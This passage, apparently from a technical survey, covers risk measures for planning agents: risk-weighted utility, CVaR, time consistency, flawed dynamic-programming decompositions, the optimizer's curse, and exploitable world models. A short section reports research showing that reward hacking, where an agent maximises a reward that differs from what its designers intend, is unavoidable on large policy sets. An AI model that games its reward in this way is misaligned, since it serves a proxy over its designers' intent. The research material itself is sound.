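| L2 | 89% | 11% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| L3 | 1% | 89% | 10% | 1.09 | 0.990 |
| L4 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, since the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize is much larger. Most also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 guarantees a million. No utilities can produce both choices. Preferring L1 requires

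$$0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1\text{m}),$$

and preferring L4 requires the opposite inequality. The risk-weighted scores match both choices.

Buchak also uses a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose that someone with diminishing marginal utility would turn down an even chance of losing \$100 or gaining \$110 at any level of wealth. Expected utility theory then implies that they would turn down an even chance of losing \$1,000 or gaining any sum, though hardly anyone is that cautious. A designer who bends a robot's cost curve to make it careful about scratches, then uses the same curve for large losses, faces the same problem of excessive caution.

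CVaR is close to a special case of Buchak's formula, with an $r$ that stays at zero until the probability passes 90 percent and then rises in a straight line to 1. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) explains why Buchak's theory excludes such a function. Her argument from means and ends requires every possible improvement to count for something, so $r$ must rise everywhere. CVaR breaks that condition. If the cost of a safe fast trip fell from 10 to 1 while a trip with a slide still cost 50, the CVaR of the fast trip would remain 50. Mixing in some expected cost fixes this. Easwaran also constructs rules that put infinite weight on the worst outcome but, unlike the ordinary worst-case rule, still count improvements elsewhere.

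### Plans that the agent later abandons

Critics reply that an agent which breaks independence can defeat its own plans. The sidewalk robot with CVaR at 10 percent does so in the following case. There is a 0.09 probability of a storm, which costs 60 whatever speed the robot had planned. The robot compares two plans before it sees the forecast. Storms make up nine of the worst ten percentage points under either plan, and slides make up the last one, so

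$$\text{fast: } \frac{0.09 \times 60 + 0.01 \times 50}{0.10} = 59, \qquad \text{slow: } \frac{0.09 \times 60 + 0.01 \times 54}{0.10} = 59.4.$$

The robot plans to drive fast. When the forecast rules out a storm, the scores return to 50 and 22, and it drives slowly instead. The possibility of a storm had reversed its choice, even though a storm would have done the same harm under either plan.

Before the forecast, the robot can also give up 0.1 for a lock that holds it to high speed. If it foresees its own change of mind, it compares 59.1 with the lock against 59.4 without, and takes the lock. This leaves it 0.1 worse off, in every kind of weather, than if it had driven fast without the lock. Briggs (2020) makes this objection to Buchak's theory in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, arguing that the theory can lead an agent to adopt a strategy when another available strategy does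 better in every possible state of the world.

Buchak has defended two ways for such an agent to act rationally over time. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and plans around them, and a *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan. Briggs argues that sophistication does not rescue the theory, and the robot that buys the lock illustrates the problem. A resolute robot keeps its 0.1, but it also drives fast in clear weather, against its current scores of 50 and 22, because of a storm that never came. Resoluteness is easy to program, but driving fast for that reason would be hard to defend to somebody the robot hit.

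Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, tries to end the dispute by fitting Buchak's agents into the orthodox theory. He describes outcomes more finely, so that winning nothing in L3 can have a different utility from winning nothing in L1. In her reply, *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak concedes that his construction is consistent, which she had doubted was possible, but objects to the utilities it yields. In one gamble with original utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6, the new ones are 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the outcome that was originally best now ranks last. Subtracting 3 from all the original utilities should change nothing, but it moves that outcome back above the one that was originally worst. Utilities whose order depends on such a shift do not measure how much the agent wants each outcome. Her objection seems right, although it counts only against someone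 who expects utilities to do more than predict choices.

Pettigrew also argues from accuracy. An expected utility maximiser values a coin bet that pays 100 or nothing at 50, and Buchak's agent values it at 25. If each agent values a bet on heads, a bet on tails and a sure 50, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the maximiser and 6,250 for Buchak's agent, however the coin lands. Buchak points out that this makes her agent's values worse estimates but does not show that the agent picks a worse bet. The argument still matters to designers, because a robot that reports its CVaR of 50 as the likely cost of a fast trip will mislead whoever sets the budget.

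Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, argue that expected utility theory rules out reasonable preferences and that no existing theory, including Buchak's, handles risk adequately.

### What designers gain and lose

An agent that maximises expected utility never reverses its plan because of an irrelevant storm and never buys a lock it doesn't need. But somebody has to state how bad every outcome is, including harm to people who never agreed to the trip, and all of the agent's caution has to come from those figures. If that person sets them honestly, expected utility is a strong choice for a company with thousands of robots, because its losses across the fleet will be close to the average anyway.

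Measures such as CVaR express losses in money or hours and set the level of caution separately, where outsiders can inspect it. Wang and Chapman note that the 10 percent in CVaR refers directly to a share of the worst cases, whereas the $\beta$ in entropic risk is only a rough weight on variance. A regulator can debate "the worst one trip in ten" without knowing utility theory. The inconsistency that Briggs describes is a real drawback for an agent that receives new information as it acts.

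Buchak's theory also has a practical drawback. An expected utility maximiser can work out the value of part of a plan once and reuse it wherever that part appears, and the Bellman equation relies on this. Briggs points out that the parts have no stable values under Buchak's theory, because the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the other possible outcomes. Buchak answers that her agents can still simplify their decisions in natural ways, but accepts that her theory has disadvantages.

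## Why risk measures are harder to use over many steps

The sidewalk robot could compare the CVaR of two speeds directly because it had only one decision to make. For a long run of decisions, planners work backwards from the last one, as the Bellman equation does. With expected cost this works because an average of averages is the overall average. If $Y$ is whatever happens at the first step, then

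$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid Y]\,\big].$$

A planner that minimises expected total cost can replace everything that may follow a state with one number, the expected remaining cost, and ignore the cost already incurred. The CVaR of the total cost doesn't decompose this way.

### How past costs change the best choice

Suppose a slide adds 40, as in the last set of examples, but the robot may also have a delay before it sets off. The delay has probability 0.05 and costs 100, and the robot knows whether it has happened before choosing a speed. The robot wants the lowest CVaR of its total cost at the 10 percent level. It has four possible policies:

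| Speed after a delay | Speed without a delay | CVaR of total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Fast | 82.0 |
| Slow | Fast | 82.4 |
| Slow | Slow | 72.0 |
| Fast | Slow | 71.6 |

The best policy is to drive fast after a delay and slowly otherwise. A delayed trip is among the worst tenth at either speed, so only its average cost matters, and driving fast lowers that by 0.8. Without a delay, a slide could still put the trip among the worst tenth, so the robot drives slowly to avoid one. The sidewalk, the actions and the probabilities are the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the robot's location can't choose a different speed for each.

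This is the right answer for CVaR, but it makes the robot five times as likely to slide because its trip has already gone badly. That may be acceptable if one company bears all the losses, but not if the delay costs the company money and the slide injures a pedestrian.

If the delayed robot instead calculated the CVaR of the rest of its trip, it would slow down, just as it did when the forecast ruled out a storm. This kind of reversal is called *time inconsistency*. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) describes an agent that considers option A less risky than option B today, but will consider A riskier tomorrow, whatever happens in between. A policy is *time consistent* if, at every stage and whatever has happened so far, the rest of it is still optimal.

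Designers need a reason beyond time consistency to prefer one set of risk measures to another. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs risk measures under which that policy is time consistent.

A *static* risk measure applies once, to the distribution of the total cost as seen from the start. A *nested* one applies at every step, to the risk that remains after the next step. Static CVaR is easier to explain, and much of the research has been on ways to compute it one step at a time.

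### A cautious planner that was too optimistic

Under the robot's best policy, the worst tenth of trips consists of all the delayed trips and the worst 5.3 percent of the others. The CVaR of 71.6 is the average of the expected cost after a delay, 114, and the CVaR at the 5.3 percent level without one, 29.2. So the risk level changes from 10 percent at the start to 100 percent after a delay, or 5.3 percent without one. Pflug and Pichler proved that the CVaR of a fixed policy can always be split this way, with the share of trips counted from each case chosen to make the result as bad as possible.

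*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) turned this into a planning method by adding the current risk level to the state. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so a planner can cover it with a grid of values. The paper presented proofs that the method finds the optimal policy, and a single calculation was supposed to give the best policy for every starting level. Other researchers adopted the method, including for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

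Eight years later, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the method scores a fixed policy correctly but can fail when it has to choose one, however fine the grid. In Hau and colleagues' example, the agent collects rewards instead of paying costs, so higher numbers are better, and CVaR at the 50 percent level is the average of the worse half of outcomes. A fair coin sends the agent to state 1 or state 2. State 2 pays 200. In state 1 the agent has three actions:

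- A pays 600 with probability 0.75 and −600 with probability 0.25.
- B pays 0.
- C pays 400 or −100 with equal probability.

With action A, the worse half of all outcomes consists of a 0.125 chance of −600 and a 0.375 chance of 200, so the CVaR is

$$\frac{0.125 \times (-600) + 0.375 \times 200}{0.5} = 0.$$

The same calculation gives 0 for B and 50 for C, so the agent should choose C.

Chow and colleagues' method considers different ways to make up the worse half. Let $w$ be the share of it that comes from state 1. In this example $w$ is also the risk level in state 1. The table gives the value of each action for several shares:

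| Share from state 1, $w$ | A | B | C | Best action's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 150 | 125 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Lowest value for any $w$ | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The true CVaR of an action is the lowest value in its column, and the highest of these is 50. The method takes the value of the best action in each row, then the lowest of those values, which is 100. This value occurs at $w = 0.5$, where A and B are tied, so the method picks one of them. It computes a CVaR of 100 for a choice whose true CVaR is 0, when another action would have given 50.

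The method has swapped the order of a maximum and a minimum. For any table of values $f(a,w)$,

$$\max_a \min_w f(a,w) \le \min_w \max_a f(a,w),$$

and here the two sides are 50 and 100. Swapping them lets the action vary with $w$, as if the agent could find out which outcomes make up the worse half before committing itself. Hindsight optimisation is too optimistic for much the same reason. The values in the table are exact, so a finer grid doesn't help, and Hau and colleagues show that raising the stakes in action A can make the loss arbitrarily large. Someone who chose this planner for its caution would have no warning from its output.

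Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to contradictory risk levels. In the example, the method's policy takes B in state 1 at levels up to 0.5 and A at higher levels. The agent arrives at level 0.5 and takes B. State 1 then always yields 0 and accounts for the entire worse half of outcomes, so the level there should have been 1. But the policy takes A at level 1, so no level is consistent with what the agent does. They also proved that the method can overestimate a policy's true CVaR but never underestimate it.

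Godbout and Durand also show that a single policy based only on the state and the current risk level cannot be optimal for every starting level. In their example, the best actions in state 1 are B, C and A for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. But under each of these best policies, the agent reaches state 1 at the same level, 0.5, so a single policy would have to choose three different actions from the same inputs. They therefore recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

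Hau and colleagues prove that value at risk has a decomposition that works for choosing policies. Its formula takes a maximum over the shares, and choosing the best action is also a maximum, so the two can be done in either order with the same result. But value at risk does not measure how bad the worst cases are.

### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

Bäuerle and Ott found a correct method in 2011 that the counterexample doesn't affect. It uses the fact that CVaR is the lowest value of $s + \mathbb{E}[\max(Z-s,0)]/\alpha$ over all numbers $s$. For a fixed $s$, the agent only has to minimise the expected amount by which its total cost exceeds $s$. The Bellman equation can solve this problem if the state includes the cost accumulated so far. The planner solves it for each $s$ and keeps the solution that gives the lowest value of the full expression.

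With a budget of 14, the sidewalk robot's expected overspend after a delay is 100 at high speed and 100.8 at low speed. Without a delay, it is 3.6 at high speed and 0.8 at low speed. The robot therefore drives fast after a delay and slowly otherwise, and the formula gives $14 + (0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 0.8)/0.10 = 71.6$, as before.

According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), the running total is enough because it lets the agent work out how its next action affects the distribution it set out to improve. The paper also notes that researchers have extended this method to expected utility and to weighted averages of CVaRs. Tracking the total makes the planning problem larger. If the planner divides the accumulated cost into 200 levels, it has 200 times as many states.

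Learning is also difficult in the original version because the agent gets no signal until the end, when it learns how much it has overspent. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, also show that the original equation's only bounded solution is zero everywhere, which gives no basis for choosing an action. In their version, the agent receives a penalty at each step for the overspend that step adds. They prove that repeated updates then converge to the right values from any bounded starting guess, and bound the error from dividing the budget into a grid. One run covers every starting risk level. This doesn't contradict Godbout and Durand, because the policy depends on the remaining budget instead of the risk level.

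An agent of this kind is *resolute* in Buchak's sense, so the delayed robot still speeds up, even though slowing down would come out better if the robot recalculated CVaR at that point.

### Applying the risk measure at every step

A nested measure removes the disagreement by making the fresh calculation the official one. The equation for nested CVaR is

$$V(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(s')\big) \Big],$$

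where $s'$ is the random next state. The agent needs no record of past costs, and the delayed robot drives slowly, as it does on any other trip. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015) points out that time consistency alone would still allow the assessment of risk to depend on the whole past, so it adds the requirement that only the current state counts.

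Nested CVaR is hard to interpret. Suppose damage costing 1,000 occurs only if two safeguards fail one after the other, each with probability 0.10. The chance of damage is 1 percent, so the static CVaR at the 10 percent level is $0.01 \times 1{,}000/0.10 = 100$. The nested CVaR is 1,000. Once the first safeguard has failed, the worst 10 percent of outcomes all involve damage, so the CVaR at that point is 1,000. The first failure is itself the worst 10 percent of outcomes at the start, so the CVaR there is also 1,000. Adding a third such safeguard lowers the static CVaR to 10 but leaves the nested one at 1,000, so an agent minimizing nested CVaR would pay 999 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000.

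Chow and colleagues object to nested measures for this reason, since they allow the worst to happen at every step. Managers who spoke to Iancu and colleagues also felt that such assessments would be too conservative. But Iancu and colleagues point out that nesting does not always overstate risk. Suppose 5 percent of trips start with a flood that costs 100, and each of the other trips has a 5 percent chance of a breakdown that costs 90. Floods and breakdowns together make up almost all of the worst tenth of trips, so the static CVaR is 92.75. The nested calculation first finds a CVaR of 45 for trips without a flood, then uses it to calculate the CVaR at the start, $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 45 = 72.5$. The nested result is too low because the trips without a flood needed a stricter level than 10 percent.

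Iancu and colleagues also show how to reliably bound a static measure. Using a plain average at one step always gives a lower bound, and using the worst case at the last step gives an upper bound. For the floods and breakdowns, CVaR followed by an average gives a lower bound of 52.25, and following it with the worst case gives an upper bound of 95.

Another shortcut is to learn the whole distribution of future rewards and then, at each step, take the action with the best CVaR of the remaining rewards. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Lim and Malik that this can produce a policy optimal for neither the static nor the nested measure.

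For agents that can't see the whole state, *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) adapts three planners to nested CVaR. It proves bounds on the estimation error after finite computation, and in tests the adapted planners had lower tail risk than the risk-neutral originals.

### Entropic risk and more general goals

Entropic risk, which averages the exponentials of costs, avoids the choice between static and nested measures. Write $\rho(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta Z}]$. Nesting it gives

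$$\rho\big(\rho(Z \mid Y)\big) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta Z}\mid Y]\,\big] = \rho(Z),$$

because the logarithm inside cancels the exponential outside. The static and nested versions are therefore the same number. A cost that the agent has already paid adds the same amount to every option, so the agent can forget it. With $\beta = 0.02$, the sidewalk robot drives slowly whether or not it has had a delay. The price is a $\beta$ that is hard to interpret and a risk that can be infinite.

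Entropic risk loses this advantage when the goal isn't a sum of costs. Santos and colleagues study goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state, such as exploring an area evenly. The value of visiting a room then depends on earlier visits, so the agent must keep a record of them. The number of possible records grows very quickly, so their planner searches only the futures it simulates from the current situation. They proved that its estimate converges to the optimum as the number of simulations grows.

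One test used a ten-by-ten grid where the agent could get stuck on difficult ground, with 128 runs per setting. A nearly risk-neutral agent had an average cost of 0.167 and a worst cost of 0.93. A very cautious one lowered the worst cost to 0.48 but raised the average to 0.30. In another test, the agent had to fetch two resources while avoiding enemies. At the most cautious setting, the agent was never defeated, but in 82 percent of runs it brought back either nothing or only the less important resource.

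### Sharing out a risk allowance

A chance constraint on a whole trip limits the probability that a bad event happens at any point. To plan one step at a time, the agent can divide this allowance among the steps. The division is safe because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

$$P(\text{slide on any stretch}) \le \sum_i P(\text{slide on stretch } i) \le \sum_i \delta_i \le \delta.$$

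Suppose a trip has five stretches, each with a slide probability of 0.10 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed, and the limit for the trip is 0.25. Splitting the limit equally gives each stretch 0.05, so the robot has to drive slowly throughout. The probabilities add up to 0.10, which leaves most of the limit unused. With an unequal split, the robot can drive fast on the one stretch where speed saves the most time, and the total is 0.18.

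Even the best division can be too strict. Driving fast on two stretches gives a sum of 0.26, which is over the limit, but the true probability of at least one slide is $1 - 0.9^2 \times 0.98^3 \approx 0.24$, which is within it. The sum is higher because it counts a trip with two slides twice.

Replanning creates a worse problem if the agent starts again with the full risk limit each time. With five stretches left, the robot may drive fast on one of them, and it chooses the first. With four left and a fresh limit of 0.25, it may drive fast on two, so it drives fast again. The same happens on every later stretch. Each plan is within the limit, but the robot drives fast all the way and has a $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$ probability of a slide. To stay within the original limit, it has to track how much of that limit it has used.

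### Tasks that never end

A delivery robot that works every day for years has no natural total cost to measure. Wang and Delage (2025), in *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*, apply risk measures step by step and minimise the long-run average. They prove that one planning algorithm and one learning algorithm converge to the optimum, but show convergence of a second learning algorithm only in experiments. The nested measures in their approach are also hard to interpret, which *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), a paper on agents that keep learning throughout their operation, lists as a typical drawback.

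*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead takes the CVaR of the cost of a single period, drawn at random from steady operation. If a period is a day, CVaR at the 10 percent level is the average cost of the worst tenth of days. This is easy to explain, and the agent doesn't need to track an accumulated cost. But the measure ignores the order of the days, so thirty bad days in a row count the same as thirty spread over a year, even if only the unbroken run would bankrupt a small company.

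## How optimisation picks out a model's errors

Most of the examples so far gave the planner correct probabilities. A real agent has to estimate them from test runs, records or a trained predictor, and its estimates will make some actions look better than they are and others worse. These errors may cancel out across all the available actions, but they don't for the one the agent picks, since an action can look best either because it is good or because the agent has overestimated it.

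### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a delivery robot can take any of ten routes, each with a true expected travel time of 16 minutes. The robot's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. On average, the route that looks fastest will have an estimated time of about 12.9 minutes but will take 16. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

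The effect does not depend on the errors being normal. Write $c_i$ for the true expected cost of option $i$ and $\hat c_i$ for an unbiased estimate of it, so that $\mathbb{E}[\hat c_i] = c_i$. Let $k$ be the option with the lowest estimate and $b$ the option with the lowest true cost. Then

$$\hat c_k - c_k \;\le\; \hat c_b - c_k \;\le\; \hat c_b - c_b.$$

The first step holds because $k$ has the lowest estimate, and the second because $b$ has the lowest true cost. The right side is zero on average, so the left side is zero or less on average. The agent should therefore expect the true cost of its choice to be at least as high as it estimated. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the same proof for an agent that maximises value.

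For $n$ equally good options whose errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average size of the mistake is

$$\sigma\, n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable.

| Number of options | Average mistake, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
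| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The last figure is half the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives that gap as 5.015. The mistake grows more and more slowly as options are added, but planners often compare thousands of plans.

The overestimate shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73 percent of the time and is too optimistic by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With gaps of three standard deviations, it picks the best one 98 percent of the time and is too optimistic by 0.07. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, and published the right numbers in a correction (2007).

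Errors that all the options share do less harm. Suppose two options are equally good, and the estimate for each is 1 too optimistic or 1 too pessimistic, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too optimistic three times in four, and the chosen option turns out 0.5 worse than estimated on average. If the two errors are always the same, the average error is zero. A robot that misjudges how slippery the whole town is will misjudge every route in the same direction, so its choice of route may be no worse.

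The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse concerns the estimate and that the decision itself may be fine. The robot with ten equally good routes loses nothing by taking any of them, but it can lose by comparing the route with the lowest estimate to an alternative whose cost it knows. Suppose it could stay in the depot at a known cost of 14. With one route to consider, it would wrongly go out whenever the estimate fell below 14, which happens 16 percent of the time. With ten routes, at least one estimate falls below 14 in 82 percent of cases, so the robot usually goes out, at a cost 2 higher than staying in the depot.

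Rare hazards make this worse. Suppose the ten routes each have a 0.10 probability of a slide, and the designers test each route twenty times. Each route has a 12 percent chance of showing no slides, so there is a 73 percent chance that at least one of the ten shows none. If the robot picks the route with the fewest slides in testing, it will usually pick one with an estimated slide probability of zero and plan as if the hazard did not exist.

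An agent that makes many choices in a row repeats the mistake. The blog post describes a decision tree in which chance first determines the agent's situation and the agent then picks the better-looking of two options. Its estimate is too optimistic in each situation, so the average over situations is too optimistic as well. A planner that uses the Bellman equation takes a minimum in every state and can make the same error. This error differs from the optimism of hindsight planning, which arises even when every probability is correct.

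Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically, by combining it with what the agent would have believed without it. Suppose experience with similar routes suggests that their true costs average 16, with a variance of 4. If both distributions are normal, an estimate $\hat c$ whose error has variance $v$ should become

$$16 + \frac{4}{4+v}\,(\hat c - 16).$$

A well-tested route with an estimate of 13 and an error variance of 1 gets a corrected cost of 13.6. A barely tested one with an estimate of 12 and an error variance of 12 gets 15. The robot now prefers the well-tested route, although the other had the lower estimate. If the distributions are right, choosing by corrected costs removes the curse. Ben-Haim asks where an agent would get those distributions, and there may be no good answer for an unfamiliar hazard. Planning for the worst plausible model doesn't require them,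 but it has its own drawback.

### How errors grow with the horizon

The optimizer's curse says which way errors push a choice. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how far an imperfect model can misjudge a policy. It concerns agents that collect rewards, with each step's reward counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The *effective horizon* is $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the value of earning 1 at every step forever. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right, but in each state it assigns up to a share $\delta$ of the probability to the wrong next states. The original lemma says that the model's error about the value of any policy is at most

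$$\delta\,h\,(h-1).$$

Doubling the horizon therefore roughly quadruples the bound. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved a better one:

$$\frac{\delta\,h\,(h-1)}{1+\delta\,(h-1)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, the two bounds are:

| Effective horizon | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Largest possible value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 10 |
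| 50 | 49 | 24.7 | 50 |
| 100 | 198 | 66.4 | 100 |

At a horizon of 100, the original bound allows an error of 198 in a quantity that can't exceed 100. The bound is too large because its proof lets the model misplace another 2 percent of the probability at every step, which adds up to all of it after fifty steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. Each step preserves at least 98 percent of the overlap, so after fifty steps the overlap is still at least $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$.

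Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches this bound, so no better bound is possible under these assumptions. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every day it works and has a 0.02 probability each day of breaking down for good. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a model that leaves out breakdowns puts the robot's value at 100. The true value is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.98) \approx 33.6$, so the error is about 66.4, which equals the bound. Lobel and Parr put the breakdown in the model instead of the real world, but the lemma applies equally to both cases. For a model error of a given size, the worst case is therefore a dead end that the model omits.

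An agent that picks the best policy in its model loses at most twice the bound on the model's error in valuing a policy, compared with the best policy in reality. The bound is doubled because the model may undervalue the best policy by the full amount and overvalue the chosen one by the same amount.

### Two percent of outcomes

Errors can be large even over short horizons if some outcomes are very bad. The lemma assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so for other scales its bounds must be multiplied by the range of the rewards. For a single action, misplacing a share $\delta$ of the probability can change the expected reward by up to $\delta$ times the difference between the best and worst rewards.

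Suppose a slide costs the sidewalk robot 10,000, perhaps because it may injure someone. A slow trip then has an expected cost of $14 + 0.02 \times 10{,}000 = 214$. A model that omits the slide correctly predicts 98 percent of slow trips and gives them an expected cost of 14. If a detour away from the street always costs 20, a robot using this model will choose the slow trip along the street because 14 is less than 20. Its average cost will then be 214, more than ten times the cost of the detour.

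This model predicts the right outcome 98 percent of the time, so a designer who scores it on accuracy may reasonably be satisfied with it. Another model might mispredict a third of all outcomes, such as which side of a lamp post the robot passes, and never cause a bad choice. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but whether a model leads to good decisions depends on the consequences of its mistakes.

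### When the model ranks policies the wrong way round

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) sets aside the size of the errors and asks whether the model gets the order of policies right. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when $T$ gives the probabilities of the next states. Two such transition models $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

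$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

If $T$ is the real world and $T'$ is the agent's model, the agent prefers the policy that is actually worse. For example, the sidewalk robot whose model omits the slide prefers the fast trip, even though the slow one is better.

The main theorem is that exploitation is almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. A set is large if it contains some policy that randomises among its actions, together with every policy close enough to it. On any such set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value.

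The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. The rankings can agree only if both values rise and fall together under every small change. For finite problems, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the two models rank policies the same way in one small region, they rank them the same way everywhere.

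Surprisingly, restricting the agent to sensible policies does not prevent exploitation. The theorem still applies if the agent considers only policies within any fixed distance of the optimum, or only nearly deterministic policies.

But the theorem promises much less trouble than its name suggests. Suppose the sidewalk robot covers two stretches, each with a slide cost of 100 and the usual probabilities. Driving fast on a stretch then adds 4 to its expected cost. Suppose the model has the second stretch right but puts the slide probability at high speed on the first at 0.09 instead of 0.10, so it thinks speeding there adds only 3. Compare two policies:

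| Policy | True added cost | Added cost in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive fast on the first stretch half the time | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Drive fast on the second stretch 45 percent of the time | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The model wrongly scores the first policy above the second, so it is exploitable. But it correctly scores driving slowly on both stretches as the best policy, so a robot that optimises will choose that one. A model is exploitable under the definition if it misranks even one pair of policies, however small the difference between them and however unlikely the agent is to choose either.

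### Finite sets and reward hacking

The definition copies an earlier one for *reward hacking*, in which the model of the world is right but the reward the agent maximises differs from what its designers want. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that reward hacking is also unavoidable on large sets of policies. But they also proved that for finite sets, under mild conditions, a designer can always find a reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, for example by treating some as tied, but never reverses the order of any two.

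*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same conditions give no such guarantee for transition models. Its counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. In any model, one policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and the third earns an amount in between. Every transition model therefore ranks the three in the same order, so there is no model whose ranking differs from the true one without reversing a pair.

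No model can be exploited in that example, because all of them agree, though the paper presents the result as bad news. The example refutes a mathematical guarantee but doesn't show that exploitation is common on finite sets. In practice, a finite set can make exploitation easier to avoid. If the sidewalk robot can only choose between always driving fast and always driving slowly, and a slide carries a penalty of 100, its model ranks the two correctly as long as its estimate of the risk is correct at low speed and above 0.06 at high speed. The paper leaves open whether any simple condition separates the safe finite sets from the others.

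### A horizon that rules out serious reversals

Small reversals rarely matter, so the paper also defines *$\varepsilon$-exploitation*, in which both models see a difference of more than $\varepsilon$ between the two policies, in opposite directions. Such a reversal requires the models to disagree about at least one of the policies by more than $\varepsilon$. Lobel and Parr's bound rules that out if the effective horizon is no longer than

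$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If $\varepsilon = 1$, the most an agent can earn in a single step, the safe horizon is about 8 steps when the model misplaces 2 percent of the probability, 11 steps at 1 percent, about 33 at 0.1 percent, and 101 at 0.01 percent. A model therefore has to be about a hundred times more accurate for an agent to plan safely ten times further ahead. The paper's rule of thumb, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, is slightly stricter and easier to remember.

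Beyond the safe horizon, at least one pair of models with that error is seriously exploitable, though not necessarily every pair. In the paper's example, one of two actions sometimes leads to permanent failure, and the model swaps the two actions.

High-cost outcomes greatly shorten the safe horizon. If costs per step can range over 1,000 and the designer wants to rule out reversals larger than 4, then $\varepsilon = 0.004$. With $\delta = 0.02$, the safe horizon is only about 1.2 steps.

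The guarantee also requires $\delta$ to hold in every state and for every action, including those the agent has no data on. A designer can seldom check this for a learned model, and test accuracy on familiar situations doesn't establish it. The results cover only problems with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can fully observe the state. They also compare policies by expected reward, so a model could meet the guarantee's conditions and still misrank policies by their worst cases.

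### Optimism measured in learned models

In the recent literature, a *world model* is usually a trained network that predicts the outcomes of an agent's actions. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) measured this optimism directly.

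Younger trained world models on about a million recorded steps from each of two simulated navigation tasks. In both, a small robot must reach a series of goals without entering a hazard, and entering one ends the run. Two planners drew thousands of random action sequences, scored them in the model and concentrated on the best ones. A third repeatedly improved a single plan by following the model's gradients, which measure how small changes in the actions would alter the result. A fourth did the same but could start from a plan found by sampling.

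Younger then compared the return that the model predicted for each plan with the return the robot went on to collect. Every planner was too optimistic, by similar amounts:

| Steps planned ahead | Average overestimate across the planners |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 to 2.56 |

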